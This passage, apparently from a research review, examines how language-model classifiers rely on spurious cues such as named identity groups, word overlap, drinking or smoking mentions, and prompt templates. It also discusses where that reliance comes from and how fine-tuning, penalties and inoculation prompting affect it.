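Naming the cues raised worst-group accuracy by 20 points and lowered average accuracy by 9. The same pattern could appear if the model simply predicted "offensive" more often. If 8 percent of the comments are toxic, and accuracy rises by 20 points on those and falls by 12 on the rest, the average changes by 0.08 × 20 − 0.92 × 12, or about −9 points. The two figures also moved in opposite directions when Adila and colleagues applied Holtzman and colleagues' correction for label preference with Ada. Average accuracy rose from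 56.2 to 73.3 percent, and worst-group accuracy fell from 43.2 to 31.2 percent.

### Swapping the identity

The clearest evidence on 2026 models comes from sentences that differ only in the group they mention. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, used 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a test suite for hate speech detection. Each template has seven versions, one each about women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. The sentence is hateful in 325 templates and not hateful in the other 96. They tested DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. On the whole suite, the models' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracies on the two labels) was between 95.3 and 96.6 percent.

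To measure the effect of the group, let e(t, g) be 1 if the model misjudges template t when it is about group g, and 0 otherwise. The excess error for group g is

Δ(g) = average over templates of [ e(t, g) − average of e(t, h) over the six other groups h ].

Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek and 1.6 for GLM. Hy4 also missed hateful sentences about immigrants 2.9 points more often. Changing the group named in the sentence changed Hy4's answer on at least one version of 10.5 percent of the hateful templates, compared with 0.9 percent for MiniMax.

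Differences on the harmless sentences largely disappeared once the wording was the same. In the full suite, some groups seemed to have more false alarms, but mainly because the suite includes reclaimed slurs for only some of them. If the difference on harmless sentences is zero, Hy4's reliance gap for women is half of 8.3, or about 4 points. This gap is small and contrary to the usual worry about such classifiers, since naming the group makes the model less likely to label a sentence hateful.

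Hy4 missed "I really can't stand women like you" but called the same sentence hateful for every other group, although each version could be read as insulting one person and not the whole group. The models also explained their answers. In 30 templates, Hy4 missed the version about women but recognized at least one other version as hateful. In 22 of these, it described the sentence about women as personal dislike or denied that it targeted a group, but cited protected status for at least one other version. These explanations may not reflect how Hy4 reached its answers, but they show that it stated different criteria for sentences that differed only in the group named.

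Detectors trained specifically for toxicity can err in the other direction, by flagging harmless texts. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), the comment-scoring service Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, including one that began "Gay people are awesome".

Other recent tests found large differences between groups but did not control the wording. In *PersonaHate* (2026), the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 92.8 percent for texts about Christians and 63.5 percent for texts about straight people. The F1 score accounts for both missed hate and false alarms. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) found accuracies from 41 to 100 percent across target groups, in a comparison that included zero-shot and reasoning models. The texts about some groups may have been harder to classify, so these figures are weaker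 evidence that the identity itself changed the answer.

### Sentiment and topic

Prompted models seem to rely less on cues when they judge sentiment. Adila and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether Amazon reviews were positive or negative, and grouped the reviews by product category. Average accuracy was 80.1 percent and worst-group accuracy was 73.5 percent. The researchers list only 25 reviews for the worst group, so a gap of this size could easily be chance.

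Edited reviews provide a stricter test. Wang and Song gave their four models 2,438 pairs of film reviews, each an original and a version in which crowdworkers had changed just enough words to reverse the sentiment. The film and most of the wording stay the same, so a model that relied on them would give both versions the same answer and get exactly one right. The models were 91.7 to 94.8 percent accurate. Since each same-answer pair contains one error, a model with accuracy *a* can give the same answer twice in at most a fraction 2(1 − *a*) of pairs, which is about 17 percent for the weakest model and 10 percent for the strongest.

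Yuan and colleagues also found that added negation phrases harmed performance less on sentiment than on entailment. Similarly, in fine-tuned classifiers, Ravuru and Srivastava's method confirmed several cues for sentence pairs but none for sentiment.

### Drinking, smoking and drug use

A model classifying clinical notes can mistake one habit for evidence of another. In *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had models classify a patient's drug use as current, past, or none/unknown from the social history in hospital notes. A made-up example in the paper reads "Patient occasionally uses alcohol. Denies any illicit drug use." The correct answer is no drug use.

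The researchers report the false-positive rate, the share of notes without documented drug use for which the model answered "current" or "past". For zero-shot Llama 3.1 70B, the rate was 66.2 percent when the patient drank and 28.8 percent when the note recorded no drinking or left it unknown. For smoking, the rates were 61.1 and 29.8 percent. These differences of 37 and 31 points correspond to the second bracket of the reliance gap, so a constant preference for "drug use" can't explain them. The researchers don't report how often the model overlooked real drug use, so the first bracket is missing.

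To find out whether the mentions caused the errors, Sakib and colleagues deleted them. Without the mentions of alcohol, the false-positive rate fell from 66.2 to 55.2 percent for drinkers and from 28.8 to 25.2 percent for the others, which narrowed the difference between the groups from 37 to 30 percentage points. Deleting the mentions of smoking narrowed the corresponding difference for smoking by only about one point. The words therefore seem to explain a small part of the effect.

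There are at least two possible reasons for the rest. Notes about people who drink may differ in other ways, such as being longer or vaguer about drugs. The deletion may also have left misleading text behind. If only the word "alcohol" is deleted, the example note starts with "Patient occasionally uses", which sounds more like drug use than the original did.

The patient's gender may also matter. Among drinkers without documented drug use, the zero-shot false-positive rate was 71.2 percent for men and 53.7 percent for women. Among the other patients, the rate was about the same for both. The percentages are consistent with groups of 104 men and 41 women. With groups of that size, the difference is about two standard errors, which is suggestive at best.

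In a follow-up, *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct whether hospital discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases for which the patient's gender has no diagnostic value. They prompted the model once with the patient described as a man and once as a woman, without changing the note. Switching the gender changed between 9.7 and 53.5 percent of the answers, depending on the disease, with hypertension the highest. Some answers may have changed because the prompt contradicted the note, for example by calling the patient a woman when the note says "he".

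### Choosing between two features

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) tested which feature models prefer when a prompt leaves the task ambiguous. Every prompt contains 16 labelled examples, so the experiment isn't zero-shot. In one version, all the examples labelled 1 are positive film reviews and all those labelled 0 are negative restaurant reviews, so the labels could stand for sentiment or topic. The model then labels texts on which the two features conflict, such as positive restaurant reviews, and its answers show which feature it follows.

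The researchers compared the original GPT-3 with text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version. Both strongly favored sentiment over surface features such as length, final punctuation or the presence of the word "food". On sentence pairs, GPT-3 tended to use features such as word overlap, while text-davinci-002 tended to use meaning. On CivilComments, neither model clearly favored toxicity over features such as the gender or religion mentioned. That result is weak evidence about how the models would respond to a zero-shot prompt asking whether a comment is toxic, because the question specifies which feature to use.

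Si and colleagues then added an instruction that named the intended feature. In their film and restaurant example, "Classify based on the topic" reduced GPT-3's preference for sentiment from 92.4 to 1.1 percent. Other preferences were harder to change. When told to judge sentence pairs by genre (government or fiction), text-davinci-002 followed genre on 71 percent of the conflicting pairs, up from 29 percent. When told to judge by word overlap, it followed overlap on 35 percent, down from 39 percent. In sentiment tasks, the model kept following sentiment when told to judge by surface features such as punctuation. It also did so in a separate test without the instruction, in which half of the examples fitted only the surface feature.

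Instructing the models to do the intended task worked only partly. Averaged over toxicity, entailment and question answering, the instruction raised the share of conflicting texts on which text-davinci-002 followed the intended feature from 59 to 71 percent. For GPT-3, the share rose only from 40 to 41 percent. Both models are long out of date, and 71 percent may understate how well current models follow a clear instruction. The results still show that instructions helped most when the model already tended to follow the intended feature or had no strong preference.

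### Telling a model to ignore a cue

Sakib and colleagues wrote a warning prompt for the drug-use task. They instructed the model to evaluate each factor independently, never assume that one behaviour implies another, extract only what the note states, and answer "none" if the information is missing. The table shows false-positive rates (%) for Llama 3.1 70B. The last two prompts contain worked examples.

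| Prompt | Drinks | Doesn't drink or unknown | Difference | Smokes | Doesn't smoke or unknown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 66.2 | 28.8 | 37.4 | 61.1 | 29.8 | 31.4 |
| Warning | 40.7 | 5.4 | 35.3 | 29.6 | 11.2 | 18.4 |
| Three examples | 48.3 | 11.7 | 36.6 | 36.4 | 18.0 | 18.4 |
| Step by step, with examples | 33.8 | 6.8 | 27.0 | 25.9 | 10.7 | 15.2 |

The warning prevented many false positives, but for alcohol it reduced them by almost the same amount in both groups. The difference between the groups' false-positive rates fell by only 2 points, less than the standard error of 4 to 5 points on each difference. For smoking, the difference fell by 13 points. A general shift towards "none" could explain even that drop, because differences between percentages tend to shrink as the percentages approach zero.

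Such a shift affects odds ratios less. In the zero-shot condition, the odds of a false positive were 3.7 times as high for smokers as for the others, and with the warning they were still 3.3 times as high. For drinkers, the ratio rose from 4.8 to 12. The warning seems to have made the model report drug use less often overall, without reducing the influence of drinking or smoking on its answers. The paper doesn't report missed cases, so it is unknown how much actual drug use the model missed as a result.

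The same warning had little effect on Llama3-Med42-70B, a version of Llama 3 adapted to medicine. Its false-positive rate for drinkers was 66.9 percent with three examples and 62.8 percent with the warning.

Vaguer instructions lowered accuracy in the follow-up study with discharge summaries. A prompt that asked for an objective, neutral evaluation corrected 20.5 percent of the model's errors but turned 3.6 percent of its correct answers into errors. Because the model had far more correct answers than errors, this was a net loss of 83 correct answers. A prompt to rely only on clinical findings led to a net loss of 126. Asking for step-by-step reasoning turned 47.5 percent of the correct answers into errors. The first two prompts didn't mention gender, so their results don't show what naming the cue would do.

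A definition can also fail to change a model's default behavior. Wang and Song added HateCheck's own definition of hate speech to the prompt. It lists sex as a protected characteristic, but the models still missed hate against women disproportionately often. The definition doesn't list immigrants, and one model missed more of the hate against them with the definition in the prompt.

An instruction that does reduce reliance can still lower average accuracy, because a cue is useful wherever it points to the correct label. Suppose a share *p* of the test texts is aligned, and the instruction lowers accuracy on those by *a* points and raises accuracy on the reversed texts by *b* points. The average then changes by

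(1 − p) b − p a.

If 90 percent of the texts are aligned, an instruction that gains 18 points on the reversed texts but loses 2 points on the aligned ones leaves average accuracy unchanged. With equal numbers of each, it would raise the average by 8 points. A hospital that chose its prompt by average accuracy on ordinary notes could therefore reject the instruction that best protects patients who drink but don't use drugs.

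## Where default reliance comes from

Llama 3.1 70B wrongly reported drug use far more often for patients who drink, although Sakib and colleagues hadn't trained it on their hospital notes. The association could come from pretraining, since people who write about drinking often write about drugs too, or from a labelled dataset that Meta used for instruction tuning. The prompt could also be responsible if asking about current or past drug use makes a positive answer more likely. The source matters for fixing the problem, because a hospital can easily rewrite a prompt but can't repeat Meta's pretraining.

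To test whether one source contributes to default reliance, researchers have to change it and keep the other two the same. This is easy for the prompt, since they can give one model several wordings and see whether the reliance gap changes. To test instruction tuning, they need to tune the same pretrained model on different instruction data. To test pretraining, they need different pretrained models tuned on the same instruction data. Such pairs are rare, so researchers often settle for testing a base model, which has had pretraining but no instruction tuning.

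### Regularities in pretraining text

*Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li et al., 2023) tested two base models, LLaMA-65B and PaLM-540B, and the instruction-tuned GPT-3.5. One cue was whether the model, when asked separately, called the hypothesis true. "George Bush resided in Texas" doesn't entail "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but a model may accept the second sentence because its training text supports it. The researchers paired the hypotheses with random premises, so "entailment" was nearly always the wrong answer. LLaMA was 1.9 times as likely to wrongly answer "entailment" when it had called the hypothesis true. The ratio was 2.0 for PaLM and 2.2 for GPT-3.5.

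Another cue was how common the wording was. "Whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol" entails "Whiskey contains alcohol", and "contains" is the more common expression. The models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to wrongly accept a hypothesis when its wording was more common than the premise's. Since the base models relied on both cues, instruction tuning isn't needed to produce this reliance. However, the researchers added four examples to the prompts because the models did little better than chance zero-shot.

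The frequency cue is hard to trace because it exists both in English generally and in labelled datasets. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, found that general verbs such as "talk" are on average about three times as common as the specific verbs that entail them, such as "whisper". In MultiNLI, the hypothesis has slightly more common verbs than the premise when the label is "entailment", and slightly rarer ones when it isn't.

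Cheng and colleagues measured how often a model scores a randomly chosen entailed pair above a randomly chosen non-entailed one. With four examples in the prompt, Llama 3 8B Instruct did so 74 percent of the time where verb frequency pointed to the correct label and 62 percent where it pointed to the wrong one. The model could have learned to use verb frequency from ordinary text, from labelled pairs or from both. Further fine-tuning on inference data widened the difference, so labelled data can at least strengthen the model's reliance on the cue.

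Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining and finetuning by swapping instruction data between models. They tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B on both Flan and Tulu-2, a smaller collection of conversations, and repeated each combination with three random seeds. They measured 32 cognitive biases instead of classification cues. One was anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in the question shifts the answer.

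The researchers then checked whether models with similar biases shared a pretrained model or an instruction dataset. They used the silhouette score, which compares each model's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group, on a scale from −1 to 1. The score was 0.104 when they grouped the models by pretraining and 0.028 when they grouped them by instruction data. Both values are low, so the groups overlap a lot, but only the grouping by pretraining was statistically significant. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B versions tuned by other developers showed the same pattern.

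The study also shows why a base model is an imperfect substitute. On a test of whether believable conclusions sway a model's judgement of valid arguments, base OLMo scored 0.04 and base T5 −0.03, both close to no bias. After their original instruction tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction datasets, most OLMo models still scored below zero and most T5 models above zero. Instruction tuning had brought out a difference that depended on the pretrained model, but comparing only the base and tuned scores would have suggested that the instruction data was responsible. A base model without a reliance gap therefore doesn't rule out pretraining as a source.

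OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in pretraining text, so the text may not explain their different results. The researchers also used only 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples, which may have weakened the effect of the instruction data.

### Labelled datasets in instruction tuning

Instruction data often include the same datasets in which researchers first found spurious cues. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection of 1,836 tasks that Google used to train Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM. The collection combines FLAN, the 2021 instruction data of Wei and colleagues, with two other large collections, P3 and Super-Natural Instructions, and adds reasoning, dialogue and programming tasks.

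*Contrastive Instruction Tuning* (2024) lists 25 datasets drawn from FLAN, including these:

| Task | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Natural language inference | MultiNLI, ANLI, CB, QNLI, RTE |
| Paraphrase and sentence similarity | Quora question pairs, PAWS (the Wikipedia part), MRPC, STS-B |
| Sentiment | IMDB, Sentiment140, SST-2, Yelp |

Tuning on this collection trains a model on all three tasks, which can affect its use of word overlap in opposite ways. MultiNLI could teach the model to rely on overlap, whereas PAWS could discourage this because it contains many high-overlap pairs that differ in meaning.

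The results of Mueller and colleagues fit the idea that Flan-PaLM learned the overlap cue from its instruction data, since it got far fewer of the non-entailed HANS pairs right than PaLM did. But tuning on 1,836 tasks changes much more than the response to overlap, and the prompts contained MultiNLI examples. Testing whether MultiNLI caused the drop would require tuning PaLM again without it, or with a version in which overlap and label are unrelated.

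### Zero-shot in name only

Testing a base model doesn't reliably avoid labelled data either, because developers also include it in pretraining. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), an eight-terabyte corpus of openly licensed text, contains tasks from Super-Natural Instructions. These include e-SNLI, a set of inference pairs with written explanations, and Jigsaw, a set of comments labelled for toxicity.

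*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) measured how much this practice can raise scores by testing 56 base models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With the same pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. After the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same task-relevant data, the lead shrank to half a point on both tests. They concluded that the lead had come mostly from more practice at the tasks.

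A further experiment suggests that part of this practice was with the question format. On two other benchmarks, the newer models had a large advantage when the questions appeared as lettered multiple choice, but no clear advantage when the researchers compared the probabilities of the possible answers as continuations of the same questions. Memorised test answers wouldn't easily explain this difference. Zero-shot classification also requires a model to choose from a list, so a high baseline may partly reflect the same practice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues didn't use aligned and reversed sets, though, so their results don't show how practice affects reliance.

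Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, named the problem of models training on examples of a task that is supposedly new to them. They tested 12 models on 16 classification datasets. They searched the published tuning data of two models, asked models to write out training examples, and compared scores on datasets released before and after each model's training data. If a search turns up examples, contamination is nearly certain, but finding none does little to rule it out. Comparing scores by release date detects more cases, but other changes over time can also affect scores.

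GPT-3.5 Turbo could produce training examples for 13 of the 16 datasets. Of 51 combinations of model and dataset without signs of contamination, only one did significantly better than always choosing the most common label. Most of these combinations involved weak models, such as GPT-J and the original LLaMA, so the result is little evidence about current models. Several 2026 models did well on the newly written car-wash scenarios in *The Model Says Walk*.

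Higher scores alone aren't good evidence of contamination. Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA, had eight examples of SST-2 in its tuning data and beat LLaMA by 14.6 points on that dataset. But it beat LLaMA by 24.2 points on CREPE, a dataset for which Li and Flanigan found no examples.

Contamination can make a reliance gap look smaller or larger. If a model has memorised the correct labels for half the test items in every group, the gap halves, even though the model still relies on the cue just as much for unfamiliar texts. The gap also halves when a model gives half its answers without regard to the text. Training on other examples of the task can widen the gap, because the model may learn to rely on the cue if it usually matches the label in those examples.

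### Sentence templates tied to a subject area

A prompt can create reliance directly, for example by stating that reviews that mention ambiance are more positive. It can also do so indirectly, if its wording resembles instructions from one part of the training data. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied this with sentence templates, which they define as sequences of parts of speech. A template is a cue for a subject area *d* when it is much more frequent there than in the data as a whole:

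P(template | d) ≫ P(template).

To test whether a model relies on the template, they used five versions of each prompt:

- **Exact:** the wording from training, as in "Where is Paris located?"
- **Synonym:** the same structure and meaning in different words ("Whereabouts is Paris situated?").
- **Antonym:** the same structure with a changed meaning ("Where is Paris undefined?").
- **Disfluent:** random words that keep the parts of speech ("Quickly sit Paris clouded?").
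- **Paraphrase:** the same meaning in a different structure ("Can you tell me where to find Paris?").

A model that answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" may be responding to the sentence's structure or just associating Paris with France. To separate these explanations, the researchers also put the same names into templates from other subject areas.

The researchers first created the correlation themselves by fine-tuning OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 facts from Wikipedia, using a different template for each kind of fact. The 13B Instruct model completed 94 percent of the facts correctly with the original template and 40 percent with a template from another area. Because the researchers had controlled which facts were paired with which templates, they had good evidence that the training caused this drop.

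Random words lowered the model's accuracy to 13 percent, so the parts of speech alone weren't enough. Antonyms lowered it only to 93 percent, which the researchers take as a sign that structure can override meaning. But one of their antonym versions changes "have a fundamental association with" to "lack a superficial detachment with". Lacking a detachment is close to having an association, so that version is a poor test of whether the model ignores meaning.

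The researchers then tested models that other organisations had trained, using FLAN's templates for Sentiment140 (a set of tweets) and e-SNLI. They couldn't tell which templates each model had seen with which texts, so they inferred this from the models' answers. If a model classified a text correctly with a template's exact wording, they called that template in-domain for the text, and otherwise cross-domain. The table gives accuracy in percent on the other four versions, first in-domain and then cross-domain.

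| Model | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sentiment140** | | | | |
| OLMo-2-7B | 85 → 48 | 46 → 33 | 15 → 14 | 59 → 24 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 33 → 33 | 67 → 22 | 83 → 56 | 50 → 67 |
| GPT-4o | 69 → 36 | 50 → 14 | 50 → 50 | 75 → 57 |
| **e-SNLI** | | | | |
| OLMo-2-7B | 61 → 46 | 35 → 29 | 33 → 31 | 48 → 43 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 84 → 81 | 53 → 53 | 60 → 56 | 72 → 73 |
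| GPT-4o | 44 → 21 | 89 → 72 | 89 → 74 | 33 → 21 |

Much of OLMo-2-7B's drop from 85 to 48 percent on Sentiment140 could come from how the researchers sorted the templates, rather than from the model tying templates to a subject area. If some instructions are clearer to a model for reasons unrelated to its training on tweets, they would usually count as in-domain because the model answers them correctly, and their synonym versions would probably be clear too. OLMo's instruction data are public, so researchers could instead sort its templates by how often they occur with each dataset.

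Reliance on sentence structure doesn't explain the pattern across versions very well either. Shaib and colleagues expect a model that relies on structure to do well in-domain even with antonyms and random words. OLMo scored 46 and 15 percent on these versions of the Sentiment140 prompts, which under their classification looks more like reliance on particular words. GPT-4o did much better on e-SNLI with antonyms or random words than with synonyms, which neither explanation predicts.

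The altered prompts are also hard to score. One asks how a tweet's attitude would "not be labeled" and then lists "positive, negative, neutral". The researchers count the tweet's original label as the expected answer, so a model that reads the question literally is marked wrong. Another model might guess from the list of labels that the user wants the sentiment and be marked correct.

Some of the samples may be very small. Llama-4-Maverick's drop from 83 to 56 percent on Sentiment140 is consistent with as few as 6 in-domain and 9 cross-domain prompts, and with so few prompts it could easily be chance. OLMo's figures require at least 39 in-domain and 21 cross-domain prompts, and at those sizes its 37-point drop would be about three standard errors.

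OLMo-2-7B is the only model for which Shaib and colleagues confirmed that training included both datasets. They call their GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative because, without knowing the training data, they can't confirm that a learned link between template and subject area caused the drops. They also didn't test reasoning models.

### Looking for a dataset's traces in a model

When developers don't publish their training data, researchers can look for traces of it in the model. Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues (2026), in *idSCD*, try to identify training datasets by the associations between words and labels that they leave behind. They build on a scoring method by Păduraru and colleagues. For a keyword *u* and a label *y*, the score is

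C(u, y) = cos(e_u, w_y) − min over all labels y′ of cos(e_u, w_y′),

where e_u is the model's vector for the keyword and w_y is the classifier's weight vector for the label. The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. A high score means that the classifier associates the word with this label much more than with the label that fits it least.

The scores for all keywords and labels together form a fingerprint of the model. To test whether a dataset was part of the training data, the researchers train a reference model on that dataset alone and correlate the two models' fingerprints.

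The researchers tested the method on classifiers for emotions, writers' native languages and sections of medical abstracts. In the emotion test, the score had a 98 percent chance of ranking a case where the dataset had been used above one where it hadn't. On the medical data, the method beat the alternatives by more than 60 percent, but the researchers had divided these abstracts by topic, which favours a method that looks for differences in content. On native languages, it did about 3 percent worse than the best alternative.

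Gobeajă and colleagues didn't test instruction-tuned models. All their classifiers came from Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, and each was trained on at most five datasets. Detecting one dataset among the 1,836 tasks of the Flan collection could be much harder. The method also needs a weight vector for each label, which an ordinary chat model lacks because it has no classification layer. The researchers suggest that other ways of scoring the associations could replace these vectors, possibly with weaker results.

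Another difficulty is that the researchers extract keywords separately for each combination of training datasets and set a score to zero if the keyword isn't on that model's list. If the lists come from the training text, as they appear to, the pattern of zeros could reveal which datasets the model trained on. Someone examining a model with undisclosed training data wouldn't have such a list.

Gobeajă and colleagues acknowledge that a match can also come from a similar dataset. Even if a model did train on MultiNLI, its reliance on overlap could have come from elsewhere.

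### What a baseline can establish

Suppose researchers take two base models, tune each with and without MultiNLI, and measure the reliance gap for word overlap with the same prompts. These results, in percentage points, are invented:

| | With MultiNLI | Without MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 30 | 22 |
| Base model B | 14 | 6 |

Removing MultiNLI lowers the gap by 8 points for both models, and using model B instead of A lowers it by 16 points with either set of instruction data. If repeated training runs gave similar figures, the researchers could conclude that both MultiNLI and the choice of base model affect reliance. They would still have to reword the prompts to find out how much of the remaining gap depends on the instruction. If MultiNLI had widened the gap only for model A, the effect would depend on the combination of base model and instruction data, and attributing it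 to one stage of training would make little sense.

A zero-shot baseline provides only one of these four figures. If it is the 30 in the first row, and the groups are otherwise comparable, it shows that the model relies on overlap with those prompts. That may be enough to decide against using the model, but it doesn't show how much of the gap would remain without MultiNLI in the training data. With a closed model such as GPT-4o, outside researchers can change the prompt but can't repeat the original training with different data, so explaining its reliance is much harder than measuring it.

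## What fine-tuning on biased data changes

Fine-tuning lets researchers control one possible source of a model's reliance on spurious cues, because they choose the training examples. They can test the model, fine-tune it, and test it again with the same prompt and texts. Any new reliance then comes from the fine-tuning rather than from the original developer's data or the wording of the instruction.

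### Word overlap before and after training

Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*. Their main model, RoBERTa-large, is a masked language model, pretrained to fill in blanks, and had no instruction tuning. To get a zero-shot result for natural language inference, they put a blank between the premise and the hypothesis and compared the probabilities of "Yes" (entailment), "Maybe" (neutral) and "No" (contradiction) there. They then fine-tuned the model with the same prompt on 16 to 512 examples per label, using five random training sets of each size.

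They repeated this for three datasets, each with an ordinary test set and a second one made up of sentence pairs with high word overlap. For SNLI, another inference dataset, the second set was the Scramble Test, with pairs such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man" and "The man is more cheerful than the woman". The table gives results zero-shot and after training on 512 examples per label, as accuracy in percent except in the Quora and PAWS row, which gives F1 scores.

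| Training data and overlap test | Ordinary test set | Overlap test set |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, HANS | 51.1 → 84.3 | 62.6 → 54.8 |
| Quora question pairs, PAWS | 35.4 → 82.1 | 51.8 → 29.6 |
| SNLI, Scramble Test | 49.7 → 88.1 | 64.7 → 50.1 |

Fine-tuning greatly improved the model on ordinary pairs but made it worse on all three overlap tests. Before fine-tuning, its accuracy on HANS was 62.6 percent. Since half the HANS pairs are entailed, this means the model labeled entailed pairs as entailed about 25 percentage points more often than it did non-entailed pairs. After fine-tuning, that gap was 10 points. The change was largest on lexical-overlap pairs, where accuracy rose to 100 percent on entailed pairs and fell below 10 percent on non-entailed ones.

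The model had some ability to tell the HANS pairs apart and used it less after training. A general preference for "entailment" can't explain this. The fine-tuned model got 84.3 percent of ordinary pairs right across three equally common labels, so it must have averaged at least 76 percent on the neutral and contradictory pairs. Hard grammar isn't enough to explain it either, because the HANS sentences were just as hard before training.

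The training sets contained very few clear examples of the shortcut. By McCoy and colleagues' counts, 1,536 random MultiNLI pairs (512 per label) would include about eight that support the overlap rule and one that contradicts it. The model probably also learned from the many pairs with high but incomplete overlap.

Adding training examples did more harm than adding training steps. Utama and colleagues trained a model on 32 examples per label for as many steps as one pass through 512 examples per label. It did better on HANS than a model trained on the larger set. They attribute this to the larger sample containing more pairs in which word overlap coincides with entailment. Repeating a small sample adds no new such pairs.

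The result doesn't depend on one prompt or model. With three automatically generated prompts, HANS accuracy fell from 61–62 percent to 53–56 percent. With RoBERTa-base and two sizes of BERT, it started lower, at 55–58 percent, and fell to about 50 percent.

These models are much smaller and older than current instruction-tuned models, some of which follow overlap by default. In zero-shot tests by Yuan and colleagues, for instance, LLaMA2-Chat-13B accepted nearly every HANS constituent pair, so biased training could hardly have made it worse at rejecting them.

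### Keeping the weights close to the start

Utama and colleagues regard the decline as a case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities when it trains on new data. To limit it, they added a penalty for moving the weights away from their pretrained values:

L = α L_task + (1 − α) (λ/2) Σ (θ_i − θ_i*)².

Here L_task is the usual training loss, θ_i is a weight, θ_i* is its value before fine-tuning, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The factor α grows during training, which gradually shifts the emphasis from the penalty to the task loss.

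With the penalty, accuracy after training was 60.2 percent on HANS instead of 54.8, 37.1 percent on PAWS instead of 29.6, and 55.4 percent on the Scramble Test instead of 50.1. The penalty prevented about two-thirds of the loss on HANS and about one-third on the other two sets. It lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on ordinary MultiNLI pairs and by about half a point on each of the other ordinary sets.

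A weaker fit to the training data doesn't explain the penalty's benefit on HANS. Freezing the model's lowest 12 layers instead of using the penalty gave slightly higher MultiNLI accuracy (83.5 percent versus 82.7 percent) but only 54.3 percent accuracy on HANS. Freezing 18 layers kept HANS accuracy higher, at 61.6 percent, but lowered MultiNLI accuracy to 76.5 percent, and the model did worse on the Scramble Test than it did with ordinary fine-tuning.

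The penalty results are consistent with forgetting, but they don't show that the model lost its ability to use grammar. It may still have that ability but give more weight to overlap. The distinction matters to someone who wants to repair a biased model, though it makes little difference to someone who only needs a classifier.

### Restaurant reviews with a clean-data reference

RoBERTa was learning the task and the cue at once, and the experiment had no version of MultiNLI without the overlap correlation. Wichers and colleagues did include a clean-data reference in their restaurant-review experiment. They tested Llama 3 8B Instruct before training, after training on the filtered reviews, and after training on reviews without the correlation (the clean data). They averaged the results over at least ten training runs with different random seeds.

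The prompts tagged each review with the aspects it mentioned. The "ambiance" tag always went with a high score in the filtered data, and the test set reversed this pairing.

Training on biased data led to clearly lower accuracy on the reversed reviews than training on clean data. Wichers and colleagues plot the accuracies without giving the values, and they don't say whether ordinary biased training made the model more or less accurate than the zero-shot baseline.

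Those are separate comparisons because fine-tuning also teaches a model the task. Suppose the starting model gets 50 percent of the reversed reviews right, the clean-data reference gets 75 percent, and the model trained on biased data gets 55 percent. Learning how OpenTable customers use the scale raised accuracy by 25 points, and the correlation lowered it by 20. A researcher with only the first and last figures would see a 5-point gain and might conclude that the biased data was harmless.

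### An instruction that describes the cue

Wichers and colleagues were mainly testing inoculation prompting, a way to train a model on biased data without it learning the bias. Researchers ask for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts, then leave out that instruction when they use the model. For the reviews, one such instruction was "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." They did not change the reviews or their labels.

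Models trained this way did much better on the reversed reviews than either the starting model or the model trained without the instruction. The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the correlation. The researchers also tried training normally and adding a sentence at test time saying that reviews in any category can have any score. This made only a small difference, and even the least effective instruction in the main comparison clearly beat it.

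The content of the training instruction mattered. Saying that reviews with the food or "shoe size" category have higher sentiment worked much worse than saying this about ambiance, so adding a sentence to the training prompt wasn't enough by itself. Stating that ambiance reviews have higher sentiment worked better than telling the model to give them higher scores. Calling ambiance a category, as the prompt did, also worked better than referring to reviews "about" ambiance.

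Inoculation also works without the tags. In another version, food was the cue and the prompt had no list of aspects, so the correlation was less obvious. Inoculation still did significantly better than all the baselines.

An inoculated model can be more accurate than the starting model on reversed reviews and still rely more on the cue. Suppose the starting model correctly classifies 50 percent of aligned reviews and 45 percent of reversed ones, and the inoculated model correctly classifies 78 and 65 percent. The inoculated model is 20 points more accurate on reversed reviews, but its reliance gap has grown from 5 to 13 points.

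The inoculated model could also still be prompted to use the cue. When the test prompt stated that ambiance reviews have higher sentiment, it was less accurate on the reversed reviews than the model trained without inoculation. A company that fine-tuned a model this way would have to keep such statements out of its later prompts.

### Predicting the effect from the starting model

Inoculation may work because the instruction does part of the job that training would otherwise do. If the starting model already favours ambiance reviews when told to, its answers fit the biased labels better, and training has less reason to change how it behaves without the instruction. Wichers and colleagues express this in a simple model, which can be written for reliance as

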